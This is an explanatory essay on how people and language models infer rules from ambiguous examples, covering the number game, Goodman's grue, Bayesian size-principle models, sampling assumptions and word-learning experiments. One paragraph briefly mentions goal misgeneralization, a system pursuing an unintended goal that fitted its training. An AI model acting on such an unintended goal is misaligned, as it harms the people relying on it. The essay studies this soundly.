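# How people and language models infer rules from ambiguous examples

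## Why a few examples leave more than one rule open

Inferring a rule from examples means going from a few observed cases to a general statement that also covers new ones. Psychologists study this as concept learning, and philosophers study it as the problem of induction. People also now commonly ask it of a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The user pastes in a few finished cases and expects the model to handle the next one the same way. For both people and models, this is difficult because the examples nearly always fit several rules that give different answers for new cases.

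Suppose a computer program prints numbers between 1 and 100 according to some fixed rule. So far it has printed 16, 8, 2 and 64. Could it print 32? What about 24, or 23?

Most people say yes to 32 and no to the other two, because they take the rule to be "powers of two". In the late 1990s Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, gave eight people these four numbers and asked how likely various other numbers were to belong with them. The ratings were close to all-or-nothing, high for powers of two and low for other numbers. (Psychologists call this task the number game. Tenenbaum's imaginary program accepted or rejected numbers, while the one in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) generates them.) But "powers of two" is only one of the rules that fit, and each rule below gives a different set of answers.

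| Rule that fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 | 32? | 24? | 23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | yes | no | no |
| Even numbers | yes | yes | no |
| Numbers below 70 | yes | yes | yes |
| Powers of two other than 4 and 32 | no | no | no |

A *consistent rule* is any rule that fits every example. The *intended rule* is the one the person who set the task had in mind. Examples are *ambiguous* when they fit two or more rules that give different answers for new cases, and almost any short list of examples is ambiguous in this sense.

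More examples help less than one might hope. Suppose a rule can be any list of which numbers from 1 to 100 are in and which are out. After four examples, each of the other 96 numbers could be in or out, so 2⁹⁶ rules fit, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A fifth example halves that, leaving about 4 × 10²⁸. For any number the program has not yet printed, exactly half of the remaining rules include it. A learner who considered all of these rules equally likely would give even odds on both 32 and 23, and would still do so after fifty examples if neither had been printed. If the numbers had no upper limit, infinitely many rules would fit any finite list of examples.

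Tenenbaum describes the rule "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" as logically possible but psychologically implausible. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) argued that no logical test can exclude such rules by their form, such as by the exceptions they contain.

### Goodman's grue

Goodman called the argument the new riddle of induction. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014), a gemologist keeps a notebook on emeralds. Up to some time *t*, every emerald in the notebook has been green, which seems to support the rule that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a new word, *grue*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. The word sorts stones by when someone examines them as well as by colour, so a stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

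Every emerald in the notebook is both green and grue, so the entries support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as they support "all emeralds are green". But for the first emerald examined after *t*, the "green" rule predicts green and the "grue" rule predicts blue. Anyone can invent an unlimited number of similar words and use them to form rules whose predictions conflict with both.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, objected along these lines to "grue" because its definition mentions a date. He held that induction should use only purely qualitative words, whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words are taken as basic. He defined a thing as *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" as basic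 words needs a date to define "green". For this speaker, a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two vocabularies are formally symmetrical, so nothing in the form or meaning of the words shows that induction should use "green" rather than "grue".

Past examples cannot justify choosing one rule over another that fits them equally well, so a learner needs some other basis for preferring one. Goodman called this basis *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses have the same track record, people choose the one whose words they have used more often in past predictions. They have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so they choose the "green" hypothesis. This account describes how people choose but doesn't guarantee that they choose well, and Goodman thought nobody could give such a guarantee. Kahane argued in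 *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that the account fails to solve the riddle, and philosophers still disagree about what would.

The negative half of the argument doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. If Goodman was even roughly right about entrenchment, a learner's preference for one rule over another comes from its history, so two learners with different histories could generalize differently from the same examples without either making a mistake.

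### Examples in a prompt

A language model's history is its training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, but a user can put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model will often continue the pattern. Using examples in the prompt this way, without changing the weights, is called *in-context learning*. *Nested Learning* (2025) credits Brown and colleagues with first defining the term in 2020.

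How language models infer rules from examples in a prompt is still largely unknown, according to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), but the paper offers a partial explanation. It shows that a transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, gives the same output with examples in the prompt as it would without them on slightly altered weights. The model doesn't calculate those altered weights, since the equivalence is purely mathematical. But the result suggests that the examples have the effect of a small, temporary retraining.

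*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, offers a description closer to the emerald example. It models each prompt as one task drawn from a population of tasks. The examples narrow down which task it is, and how much a model can infer from a few of them depends on the population it trained on. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats the prompt as evidence, in this case about which of the concepts acquired in training applies. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the model does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to a list of candidate rules. Training has produced a shortcut whose predictions can be similar to those Bayes' rule would give.

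So a model, like the gemologist, brings preferences to the examples. It got them largely from text that people wrote, in which "green" is common and "grue" appears mainly in philosophy. That is some reason to expect its preferences to resemble human ones, though not a strong one, since learning from what people have written differs from growing up as a person. Experiments are needed to find out how similar the preferences are. For example, *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares people and models on the number game.

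### Telling the mistakes apart

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a test from examples that fit more than one rule. A learner sees sentences labeled X or Y and has to label a new one. Suppose "The bear is in the meadow" is labeled X and "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled Y. X might mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that the scene is outdoors. "The researcher is in the meadow" would be Y under the first rule and X under the second, and the two examples don't show which rule is correct.

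Tamkin and colleagues use the sentence *the nurse handed the doctor her phone* to contrast ambiguous input with an ambiguous rule. The task of saying whom "her" refers to is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer. A hundred solved pronoun puzzles would make the task clearer still but wouldn't show whose phone it was, whereas one more well-chosen example would settle the rule in the bear and meadow example. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) examined repeated translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences and found that models tend to settle on a frequent reading. This finding is about ambiguous input, so it shouldn't count as evidence about how models choose among rules.

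A learner can also find the right rule but apply it badly. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found many such cases in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They tested three reasoning models of the time (models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering) on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid of each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The models had to give the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When they received the puzzles as pictures, their accuracy on the grids collapsed, but a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea. One of their difficulties was reading the size of the grid from the image. Scoring only the finished grids would have made it look as if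 the models had missed the idea.

The written rules also allowed Beger and colleagues to separate two kinds of error that would be scored the same. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects. That rule did not fit every demonstration, so ambiguity in the examples does not explain the error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from a text version in which digits stood for colours, proposed ranking the shapes by size, breaking ties by the colour's digit, and removing the first two. This rule is odd but fits every demonstration, so Beger and colleagues class it as "correct-unintended" rather than incorrect, even though it gave the wrong grid on the test.

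An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to return the middle colour of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This rule fit the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer.

Answers alone can mislead, as the number game shows. A learner who overlooks the 2 and guesses "multiples of four" will say yes to 24, and so will a careful learner who guesses "even numbers." To tell them apart, it helps to ask for the rule or to choose test cases for which the candidate rules give different answers. A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined.

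### What people would have said

A model may pick a rule that fits the examples but isn't the intended one. One way to judge that choice is to compare it with the answers people give when shown the same material. Those answers are called a *human baseline*.

To make the comparison fair, Tamkin and colleagues showed participants exactly the input that the models received, had them type their answers into a box, and gave each person only one set of examples so that nobody could carry over lessons from another. When the instructions left out the relevant feature and there were only two examples, people mostly scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing. But they scored 100% when the intended rule depended on whether the sentence contained a negation ("may not be in the film studio"), even though the examples fitted a rule about proper nouns equally well. Tamkin and colleagues suggest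 that negation may be especially salient to people. If so, the perfect score reflects a preference that happened to match the intended rule, and that preference would not have helped if the intended rule had been about proper nouns.

As the number of labelled examples rose to twenty, which left almost no doubt about the rule, the best of the 2022 models outperformed the human participants. Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling this superhuman, because the participants were only one sample of people and may have grown tired or distracted.

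Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing prompts for its Claude models, recommends varying the examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". It also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who has little context: "If they'd be confused, Claude will be too." This can reveal a confusing prompt, but few people are confused by 16, 8, 2 and 64. They are confident they know the rule, and if the programmer meant a different one, the programmer will discover the mistake only by checking the colleague's answers.

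Suppose the programmer meant even numbers, and a model rejects 24. The model has not learned the intended rule, and in a system that acts on what it learns, such an error could do much more harm than one bad answer. AI safety researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for systems that pursue an unintended goal that fitted their training. But the model's rule is consistent with all the examples, and Tenenbaum's participants overwhelmingly followed the same rule, so it is unclear whether the model has failed.

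## How people generalize in the number game

Tenenbaum found that eight people answered confidently when they had seen 16, 8, 2 and 64, but were unsure about almost every other number when they had seen only 16.

On each trial, Tenenbaum showed participants one or more random numbers that an imaginary program accepted, and they judged how likely it was to accept each of 30 other numbers. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, according to Ellis (2023), who later tried to model the same ratings in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. The trials with a single number came first so that the longer sets could not bias those ratings.

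After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They found 8 a little more acceptable than 9 or 6, and 17 more acceptable than 87. After seeing only 60, they rated 50 above 51 and 63 above 43. Shared arithmetic properties (16 and 8 are both powers of two) and closeness (17 is next to 16) both raised the ratings somewhat. Psychologists call this *similarity-based generalization*, meaning that people are more willing to accept a new case the more it resembles the examples.

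With four examples, how people generalized depended on which numbers they saw. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they switched to *rule-based generalization*: they accepted multiples of ten and rejected nearly everything else, as they did with powers of two after 16, 8, 2 and 64. But after 16, 23, 19 and 20, they judged numbers by how close they were to the examples. Their ratings fell gradually on either side of the examples and dropped below one half about two or three numbers beyond the largest or smallest, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring examples. All eight people produced more or less the same slope, even though logic didn't require it and some complicated rule could have picked out exactly those four numbers.

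Even the rule-based answers were not all-or-nothing. According to Ellis, people who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64 rated powers of two as almost certain to fit and odd numbers such as 23 as extremely unlikely, but they considered other even numbers such as 24 somewhat plausible.

Many psychologists in the 1990s explained results like these with two mental systems, one for applying rules and one for comparing new cases with remembered ones. This doesn't explain why people use one system after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 and the other after seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20. Tenenbaum argued that a single calculation produces both patterns.

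### Candidate rules and starting weights

The calculation begins with a fixed list of candidate rules, the *hypothesis space*. Each rule is a set of numbers between 1 and 100, however it is worded. Tenenbaum's list has 5,083 rules, of which 33 are mathematical: odd numbers, even numbers, squares, cubes, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers that end in the same digit. The other 5,050 are intervals, one for every range of consecutive numbers, such as 16 to 23.

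Tenenbaum took these two families from earlier research in which people judged how similar the digits 0 to 9 are to one another. A statistical analysis of those judgments had grouped the digits either by arithmetic, as with 2, 4 and 8, or by closeness, as with 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The model's list leaves out nearly all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sets of numbers between 1 and 100, including "powers of two other than 4 and 32", so most of the narrowing happens before the first example. In *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, Tenenbaum (1999) marvels that four examples let people settle on one concept out of a billion billion billion, but in the model the examples only narrow down the concepts already on the list.

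Each rule on the list has a *prior*, a weight for how plausible the learner finds the rule before seeing any examples. Tenenbaum divided half of the total weight equally among the mathematical rules and gave the other half to the intervals, favoring those of medium size. Because there are many more intervals, a mathematical rule starts out about 150 times as plausible as an average interval. The split between the two kinds of rule and the preferred interval size were both adjustable, so the model had some freedom to fit the ratings.

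### The advantage of narrower rules

Suppose the true rule is "even numbers" and the program picks its examples at random from the 50 even numbers up to 100. The chance that it picks 16 is 1 in 50. If the true rule is "powers of two", the program has only seven numbers to pick from (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and the chance is 1 in 7. More generally, if a rule covers |h| numbers, the probability of *n* particular examples is

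(1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as all of them fit the rule. If even one doesn't fit, the probability is zero. This quantity, the probability of the examples if a given rule were the true one, is the rule's *likelihood*. (The formula holds only if the examples are random draws from the rule's own members, an assumption called strong sampling.)

A single 16 therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1. Each further power of two multiplies the ratio by 50/7, so after four examples it is (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a summary of the thesis for students, leaves 1 out of the powers and so gets almost 5,000 to 1. Among the rules that fit the examples, those that cover fewer cases gain support, and they gain more with each further example. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. The intuition is that four powers of two in a row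 would be a *suspicious coincidence* if the program accepted every even number.

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior. It multiplies the two for each candidate, then divides by the total over all candidates so that the new weights add up to 1:

P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) / (sum of the same product over all rules)

The result is the rule's *posterior*, its plausibility after the examples are seen. The entry on Bayesian models of cognition in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, illustrates the formula with grey clouds on a summer day. Rain and a nearby forest fire would explain the clouds about equally well, but rain is the better guess because fires are rarer. Sunny days are more common than either, but they seldom have grey clouds.

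A learner's prior may also favor the broader rule. Suppose someone initially finds "even numbers" ten times as plausible as "powers of two" and considers no other rules. The table shows how the odds change as 16, 8, 2 and 64 appear one at a time. The last column gives this person's probability that the program also accepts 24, which is even but not a power of two.

| Examples seen | Odds if both rules start equal | Odds if "even numbers" starts 10 to 1 ahead | Probability of 24 in the second case |
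|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 for even numbers | 91% |
| 1 | 7 to 1 for powers of two | 1.4 to 1 for even numbers | 58% |
| 2 | 51 to 1 for powers of two | 5 to 1 for powers of two | 16% |
| 3 | 364 to 1 for powers of two | 36 to 1 for powers of two | 3% |
| 4 | 2,603 to 1 for powers of two | 260 to 1 for powers of two | 0.4% |

A learner's prior determines which rule they favour after one example but has little effect after four. Two learners with quite different priors can therefore end up agreeing, provided that both consider the rule and that the competing rules differ a lot in size. The size difference matters for 60, 80, 10 and 30. There are 10 multiples of ten and 20 multiples of five, so four examples favour multiples of ten by only 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

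### Powers of two except 32

On its own, the size principle would give absurd results. "Powers of two except 32" covers six numbers and "powers of two" covers seven, so the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 are (7/6)⁴, or about 1.9, times as probable under the rule with the exception. Murphy explains that the absence of 32 from the examples is a small coincidence under "powers of two" but is guaranteed if the rule excludes 32. If the rule leaves out 4 as well, the figure rises to 3.8. The bare list "16, 8, 2 and 64" has the highest likelihood, 9.4 times that of "powers of two", but a learner who adopted it as the rule would never accept a new number.

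Only the prior can correct this. A learner who initially considers "powers of two" 1,000 times as plausible as the version without 32 will still favour it by about 540 to 1 after four examples. Enough evidence could still change the learner's mind. If the program kept producing powers of two but never 32, the version without 32 would become the more plausible rule at the 45th example.

Tenenbaum goes further and leaves the exception off his list of rules, so no number of examples could make it a possible conclusion. Murphy points out that this is equivalent to giving the rule a prior of zero. For example, a child and a mathematics professor could share one list of rules but reach different conclusions from the same numbers, because the child's prior for the advanced rules is zero.

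The model doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because it assumes a preference for "powers of two" over contrived variants of it, much as entrenchment assumes the past use of "green". It then computes what should follow from that preference given the examples.

The right preference also varies with the subject. Murphy gives the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 seems likely to belong and 1183 doesn't. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 seems likely to belong and 400 doesn't.

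Researchers can try to infer people's priors from their answers. *Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models* did this with 250,000 ratings from a number game, estimating how readily people use operations such as addition and multiplication to form a rule. The fitted model's predictions correlated highly with people's generalizations, but there were some qualitative mismatches.

### Adding up the candidates

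After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one rule has nearly all the posterior weight, and the learner can apply it. After 16 alone, many rules are still plausible. Tenenbaum's model averages over them instead of choosing one, which is called *hypothesis averaging*. The probability that a new number belongs is the total posterior weight of all the rules that include it.

Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive version of the model, shows how the model adds up the weights of possible rules when the only example is 16. "Powers of four" has a weight of 0.33 and "powers of two" 0.16. Squares and numbers ending in 6 have 0.10 each, multiples of eight 0.08, multiples of four 0.04 and even numbers 0.02. Intervals share the rest. The model gives 32 a probability of 0.34, with 0.30 from the rules for powers of two, multiples of eight, multiples of four and even numbers, and 0.04 from intervals containing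 both 16 and 32. It gives 64 a probability of 0.74, because 64 is also a square and a power of four. The probability for 17 is 0.15, all from intervals, and the probability for 87 rounds to zero.

These answers are graded, like people's, even though each rule in the sum either includes a number or excludes it. They don't exactly match people's answers, since Ellis puts the human rating of 64 at around 50% after seeing only the number 16.

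Averaging also explains the slope after 16, 23, 19 and 20. None of the mathematical rules fits all four numbers, so only intervals remain. The narrowest, 16 to 23, covers eight numbers, and the next narrowest cover nine. The four examples favour the eight-number interval over a nine-number one by (9/8)⁴, or about 1.6 to 1, compared with 2,600 to 1 for powers of two over even numbers. The weight is spread thinly across the 1,248 intervals that contain all four examples.

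If every interval is equally plausible beforehand, which simplifies Tenenbaum's prior, the sum gives probabilities of 75% for 24, 58% for 25, 46% for 26 and 22% for 30. The probability falls below one half three numbers beyond the largest example, about where people's ratings did. That distance follows from the sizes of the overlapping intervals rather than being built into the model. When the examples are further apart, the probability falls more slowly.

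Learners need many more examples to settle on one rule when nearly all the candidates overlap like this. In another of Tenenbaum's experiments, the candidate rules were rectangles, each covering a range of values on each of two scales, and people needed about 50 examples to converge on the narrowest one.

Tenenbaum tested whether the model needs both the size principle and averaging by removing them one at a time. Without the size principle, the model uses only whether each rule fits the examples. This version does well after one example, but its generalizations don't narrow as more consistent examples arrive. Murphy illustrates the problem with a learner who considers just three rules after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64: powers of two, even numbers, and all numbers up to 100. Two of the three rules include 88 and one includes 87, so the learner gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Seeing a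 hundred more powers of two would not change either probability.

A version of the model without averaging uses only the narrowest rule that fits the examples. This works when the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. But after 16 alone, the narrowest mathematical rule is "powers of four", so this learner would reject 8 and 32. As Murphy notes, it would then have to accept more numbers as it saw more examples, whereas more evidence ought to narrow a learner's predictions. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle and 47% without averaging.

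### A larger test

That 91% comes from eight people and from sets that Tenenbaum designed to be clear cases: a single number, four numbers with an obvious rule, or four numbers close together. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) collected far more varied answers, using 255 sets of examples and 606 participants. These participants again generalized both by rules, such as "even numbers", and by closeness, such as "numbers near 50".

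Participants in this larger study said yes or no to each test number, and researchers use the share who said yes as the human answer. A share of 50% is harder to interpret than a rating of 50%, because the totals don't show whether everyone was torn or half were sure of one rule and half of another. OECS reports that people tend to give each answer roughly in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. If so, the share would track individual uncertainty fairly well.

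In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang compared Tenenbaum's model with people's answers to 51 of these sets. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the share of people saying yes was 0.66. The model therefore explained about 44% of the variation, less than half of what it explained on the original sets. The two studies measured answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the original, hand-picked sets probably made the model look more accurate than it is.

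To find out what the Bayesian model was missing, Lake and colleagues trained a neural network in two stages. First, they generated 100,000 practice problems from the Bayesian model by drawing a rule from the model's prior, drawing examples from the rule and asking about further numbers. They trained the network on these problems until its answers matched the model's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997 on the 51 test sets. Then they trained the same network further on people's answers to 178 other sets, and used another 26 to decide when to stop. This second stage let the network keep whatever helped predict people's answers and drop the rest. Afterward, its correlation with human answers on the 51 test sets was 0.81.

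A network trained only on the human answers, without the first stage, reached a correlation of just 0.54. With so few sets to learn from, a network needs to start with something like Tenenbaum's rules and intervals. This is evidence that the Bayesian model captured a good part of how people generalize.

The Bayesian model does not capture how most people generalize from 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of six up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so two examples favour "multiples of six" over "even numbers" by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. The model therefore gives "multiples of six" a weight of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. Most people either missed the multiples of six or found them less compelling. When Lake and colleagues approximated the tuned network's answers as a mixture of a few simple rules, "even numbers" had a weight of 0.46.

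That mixture also included "numbers ending in 6", although 78 doesn't end in 6. A rule that fits only some of the examples is a *partial-match rule*, and its likelihood under Tenenbaum's formula is zero.

The set 8, 80 and 48 produced the same kind of disagreement. The Bayesian model puts 0.89 of its weight on "multiples of eight". The tuned network's answers look more like a blend of "multiples of eight" (0.26), "ending in 8" (0.24) and "even numbers" (0.17), although 80 doesn't end in 8. People also accepted numbers in the 80s, apparently because of the 80, and even the tuned network did not predict this.

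Changing the model's priors, for example by giving "even numbers" a larger starting weight, does little to bring it closer to human answers. Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior to those answers for every one of the 5,084 rules in their version of the model, and the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when they also let the likelihoods vary, so that some members of a rule could be more likely examples than others and one misfit didn't have to eliminate the rule. The mismatch therefore seems to come mostly from how the model connects rules to examples. In the original model, every member of a rule is an equally likely example and one misfit eliminates the rule, but people don't seem to reason that strictly.

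Ellis had more success with the prior. In Ellis's model, a language model looks at the examples and proposes 50 to 100 candidate rules in plain English, which are then weighed using Bayes' rule. With a prior tuned to human judgments, the model came very close to the average ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants. But Ellis's test was easier than the one Lake and colleagues used, because Ellis held back single test numbers from familiar sets of examples, while Lake and colleagues held back whole sets. Ellis's likelihood also allows a small chance that an example is unrelated to the rule, so a candidate isn't eliminated when an example doesn't fit it.

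Ellis's more lasting point may be the estimate that each person would need to think of only a couple of dozen rules, since few people could weigh 5,000. If so, people who see 66 and 78 might choose "even numbers" over "multiples of six" because they never think of the second rule. Both numbers are obviously even, but noticing that six divides 78 takes some arithmetic.

### What people do and what an ideal learner does

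Tenenbaum's model describes what a learner should conclude, given certain assumptions. People's answers came strikingly close to the model's, which encouraged researchers to treat it as a description of people. OECS makes a more modest case for such models, which is that knowing the ideal solution helps us see where people depart from it. The answers to 66 and 78 are one such departure. What people do and what an ideal learner does are therefore different baselines, and a learner can match one without matching the other.

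Neither is simply the correct answer. Ellis observes that there is no ground truth about whether 30 belongs with 60. The ideal learner is ideal only relative to a list of rules, a prior and an assumption about where the examples came from. If any of these changes, so does the ideal answer, as it does for Murphy's child and professor.

Some tasks have a true rule, so the baselines can be compared with it. Lake and colleagues applied their method to an older experiment in which people saw groups of coloured shapes and learned from feedback which ones counted as "wudsy" under a hidden rule, such as "the largest blue object in the group". People leaned towards simpler rules than the Bayesian model did. For example, some accepted blue objects that weren't the largest. Tuning the network on people's answers made it much better at predicting those answers, but no better at finding the true rule.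 It labelled 69% of the objects correctly both before and after tuning. Ellis, by contrast, found that tuning a prior to people also improved average accuracy on concept-learning tasks.

If the examples are 66 and 78, the Bayesian model almost rules out 20. Judging by the tuned network, though, a good share of people would accept 20 as another even number. A researcher who used the Bayesian model as a stand-in for human answers would therefore penalize a learner for accepting 20, even though many people do the same.

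## Why it matters how the examples were chosen

In Tenenbaum's number game, the examples are picked at random from the numbers the program accepts. Suppose instead that a friend chooses 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program accepts each one. The learner sees the same four numbers, but it is no longer much of a coincidence that they are all powers of two. Perhaps the friend likes powers of two and would have chosen the same numbers even if the program accepted every even number.

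Tenenbaum's game uses strong sampling, but the friend's numbers come from *weak sampling*, in which someone picks cases without regard to the rule and then finds out which ones fit. Under weak sampling, the chance that the friend types a particular number is the same whatever the rule is, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. That leaves only the chance that the program accepts the number, which is 1 if the number fits the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

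| | Strong sampling | Weak sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of *n* examples that all fit | (1/size of the rule)ⁿ | 1 |
| Likelihood if any example doesn't fit | 0 | 0 |
| Powers of two against even numbers, after 16 | 7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Powers of two against even numbers, after 16, 8, 2 and 64 | 2,603 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Under weak sampling, as in Tenenbaum's model without the size principle, a new example can eliminate a rule but can't change the odds between two rules that survive. A learner who starts at 10 to 1 in favour of "even numbers" over another rule keeps those odds until a number comes up that fits only one of them. If the friend types 24 and the program rejects it, the learner eliminates "even numbers".

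### One Dalmatian or three

Learning a word poses the same problem as the number game. Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, and seeing more Dalmatians can't rule out the broader meanings, because every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal. A learner who assumes weak sampling gains nothing from these extra examples, but one who assumes strong sampling should start to doubt the broader meanings, because it would be odd to see only Dalmatians if "fep" meant dog.

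Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) gave this problem to 22 students. A puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke another language, needed help finding feps. The students saw one or three labelled photographs and then picked out the other feps from a set of 24, which included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. After one Dalmatian, they chose 76% of the other dogs. After three Dalmatians, they chose 16%. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, the figure rose to 91%. (The percentages also include trials with peppers and trucks, which worked the same way.)

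People tend to assume that a new word names an everyday category such as "dog", so the model gives such categories a higher prior. One Dalmatian example isn't enough to overcome that preference, but three are. As in the number game, the model's generalizations stopped sharpening with more examples when Xu and Tenenbaum removed the size principle.

Three- and four-year-olds did much the same with real toys, choosing 40% of the other members of the everyday category after one example and 6% after three. In another experiment, four-year-olds narrowed the word's meaning after hearing it used once for each of three similar objects, but not after hearing it three times for one object. Strong sampling predicts this difference because each object counts as one draw, however often someone names it. A learner who only counted how often the word went with spots would treat the two cases alike.

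### Together or one at a time

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected a simpler cause. People who see three Dalmatians side by side may compare them and notice the details they share, without thinking about how the examples were sampled. Outside the laboratory, people also rarely see several Dalmatians at once while someone names them.

Spencer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with adults, first with the pictures side by side and then with the pictures in sequence, one second each. When the pictures were side by side, the share of other dogs (or peppers, or trucks) that people chose fell from 48% after one example to 11% after three. When the pictures were in sequence, it rose from 31% to 53%. Six examples in sequence didn't narrow the choices either, although by the size principle six should have a stronger effect than three.

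In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) could not reproduce this result, which had looked like a serious problem for the sampling account. They gave each of 511 people a single trial, and three examples narrowed people's choices whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence. Three copies of one picture worked about as well as three different pictures. That is a little surprising given how the four-year-olds behaved, though an adult may take a second copy to stand for a second dog.

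Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, found a likely explanation by running twelve versions of the experiment with 50 people each. They reproduced both the original result and the reversal, depending on the order of the trials. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown adults the single examples first, while Spencer and colleagues, in their sequential experiments, had shown the sets of three first.

Lewis and Frank measured the narrowing as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. When the single examples came first, *d* was between 1.1 and 1.4, whether the pictures were shown together or in sequence. When the sets of three came first, *d* was about zero for pictures shown together and negative for pictures shown in sequence.

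Lewis and Frank think that someone who has just seen three chili peppers treats a single pepper on a later trial as the fourth. People did interpret a single example more narrowly when it came later. Spencer and colleagues had checked for an effect of order in two supplementary experiments and decided there was none, but order seems to have mattered. When the sets of three came first, the gaps were 25% against 17% and 16% against 11%, much smaller than 48% against 11%.

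One weakness of this explanation is that giving the later pepper a new name, as some versions did, made no difference. People should have taken the new name as a sign that the pepper illustrated a different word. Lewis and Frank suggest that people paid little attention to the names because nobody tested them on what the names meant.

Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed existing data and concluded that the number of examples and their timing each affect how broadly people generalize. Caplan also points out that many mental processes besides statistical inference could produce the narrowing. So the effect now looks reliable, at least when earlier trials don't interfere, but it doesn't establish that people reason about where examples come from.

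### Who picked the examples

A more direct test keeps the examples the same and changes who picks them. Xu and Tenenbaum ran such a test in a separate study, which Lewis and Frank describe and repeat in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. In one group, a teacher who knew the word pointed out three objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the teacher pointed out one object and the learner guessed two more. The learners made safe guesses, choosing objects just like the first, so both groups ended up with three similar examples. But a learner's own guesses are weak evidence of how broad the word is, because the learner would have made them whether the word was narrow or broad. As this reasoning predicts, people generalized more narrowly from the teacher's examples than from their own.

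The original effect was very large, with a *d* of 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children. It was also very uncertain. Only 14 adults took part, and their true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 2.97. Lewis and Frank's first three replications found no statistically reliable difference. The last two used objects that looked more alike within each narrow kind, and both found a reliable difference, with a *d* of 0.59 and 0.71. For the final one, they fixed the sample size in advance and recruited 500 people.

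Pooling all seven results gives a *d* of 0.53, about a third of the original estimate for adults. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because Lewis and Frank had to drop learners who guessed outside the narrow kind, and those learners were probably the most inclined to interpret the word broadly.

A medium-sized average can also hide large differences between people. Lewis and Frank cite Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), who found that people vary a great deal in how strongly they assume that examples come from the rule. To show how much this could matter, the table gives the conclusions that hypothetical learners should reach after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64. These learners consider only two rules, and they think each number has some chance of being drawn from the rule and is otherwise drawn from all the numbers up to 100.

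| Chance that each number came from the rule | How strongly the examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" | Probability of 24, for a learner who started 10 to 1 for "even numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (strong sampling) | 2,603 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 674 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 20 to 1 | 33% |
| 0% (weak sampling) | 1 to 1 | 91% |

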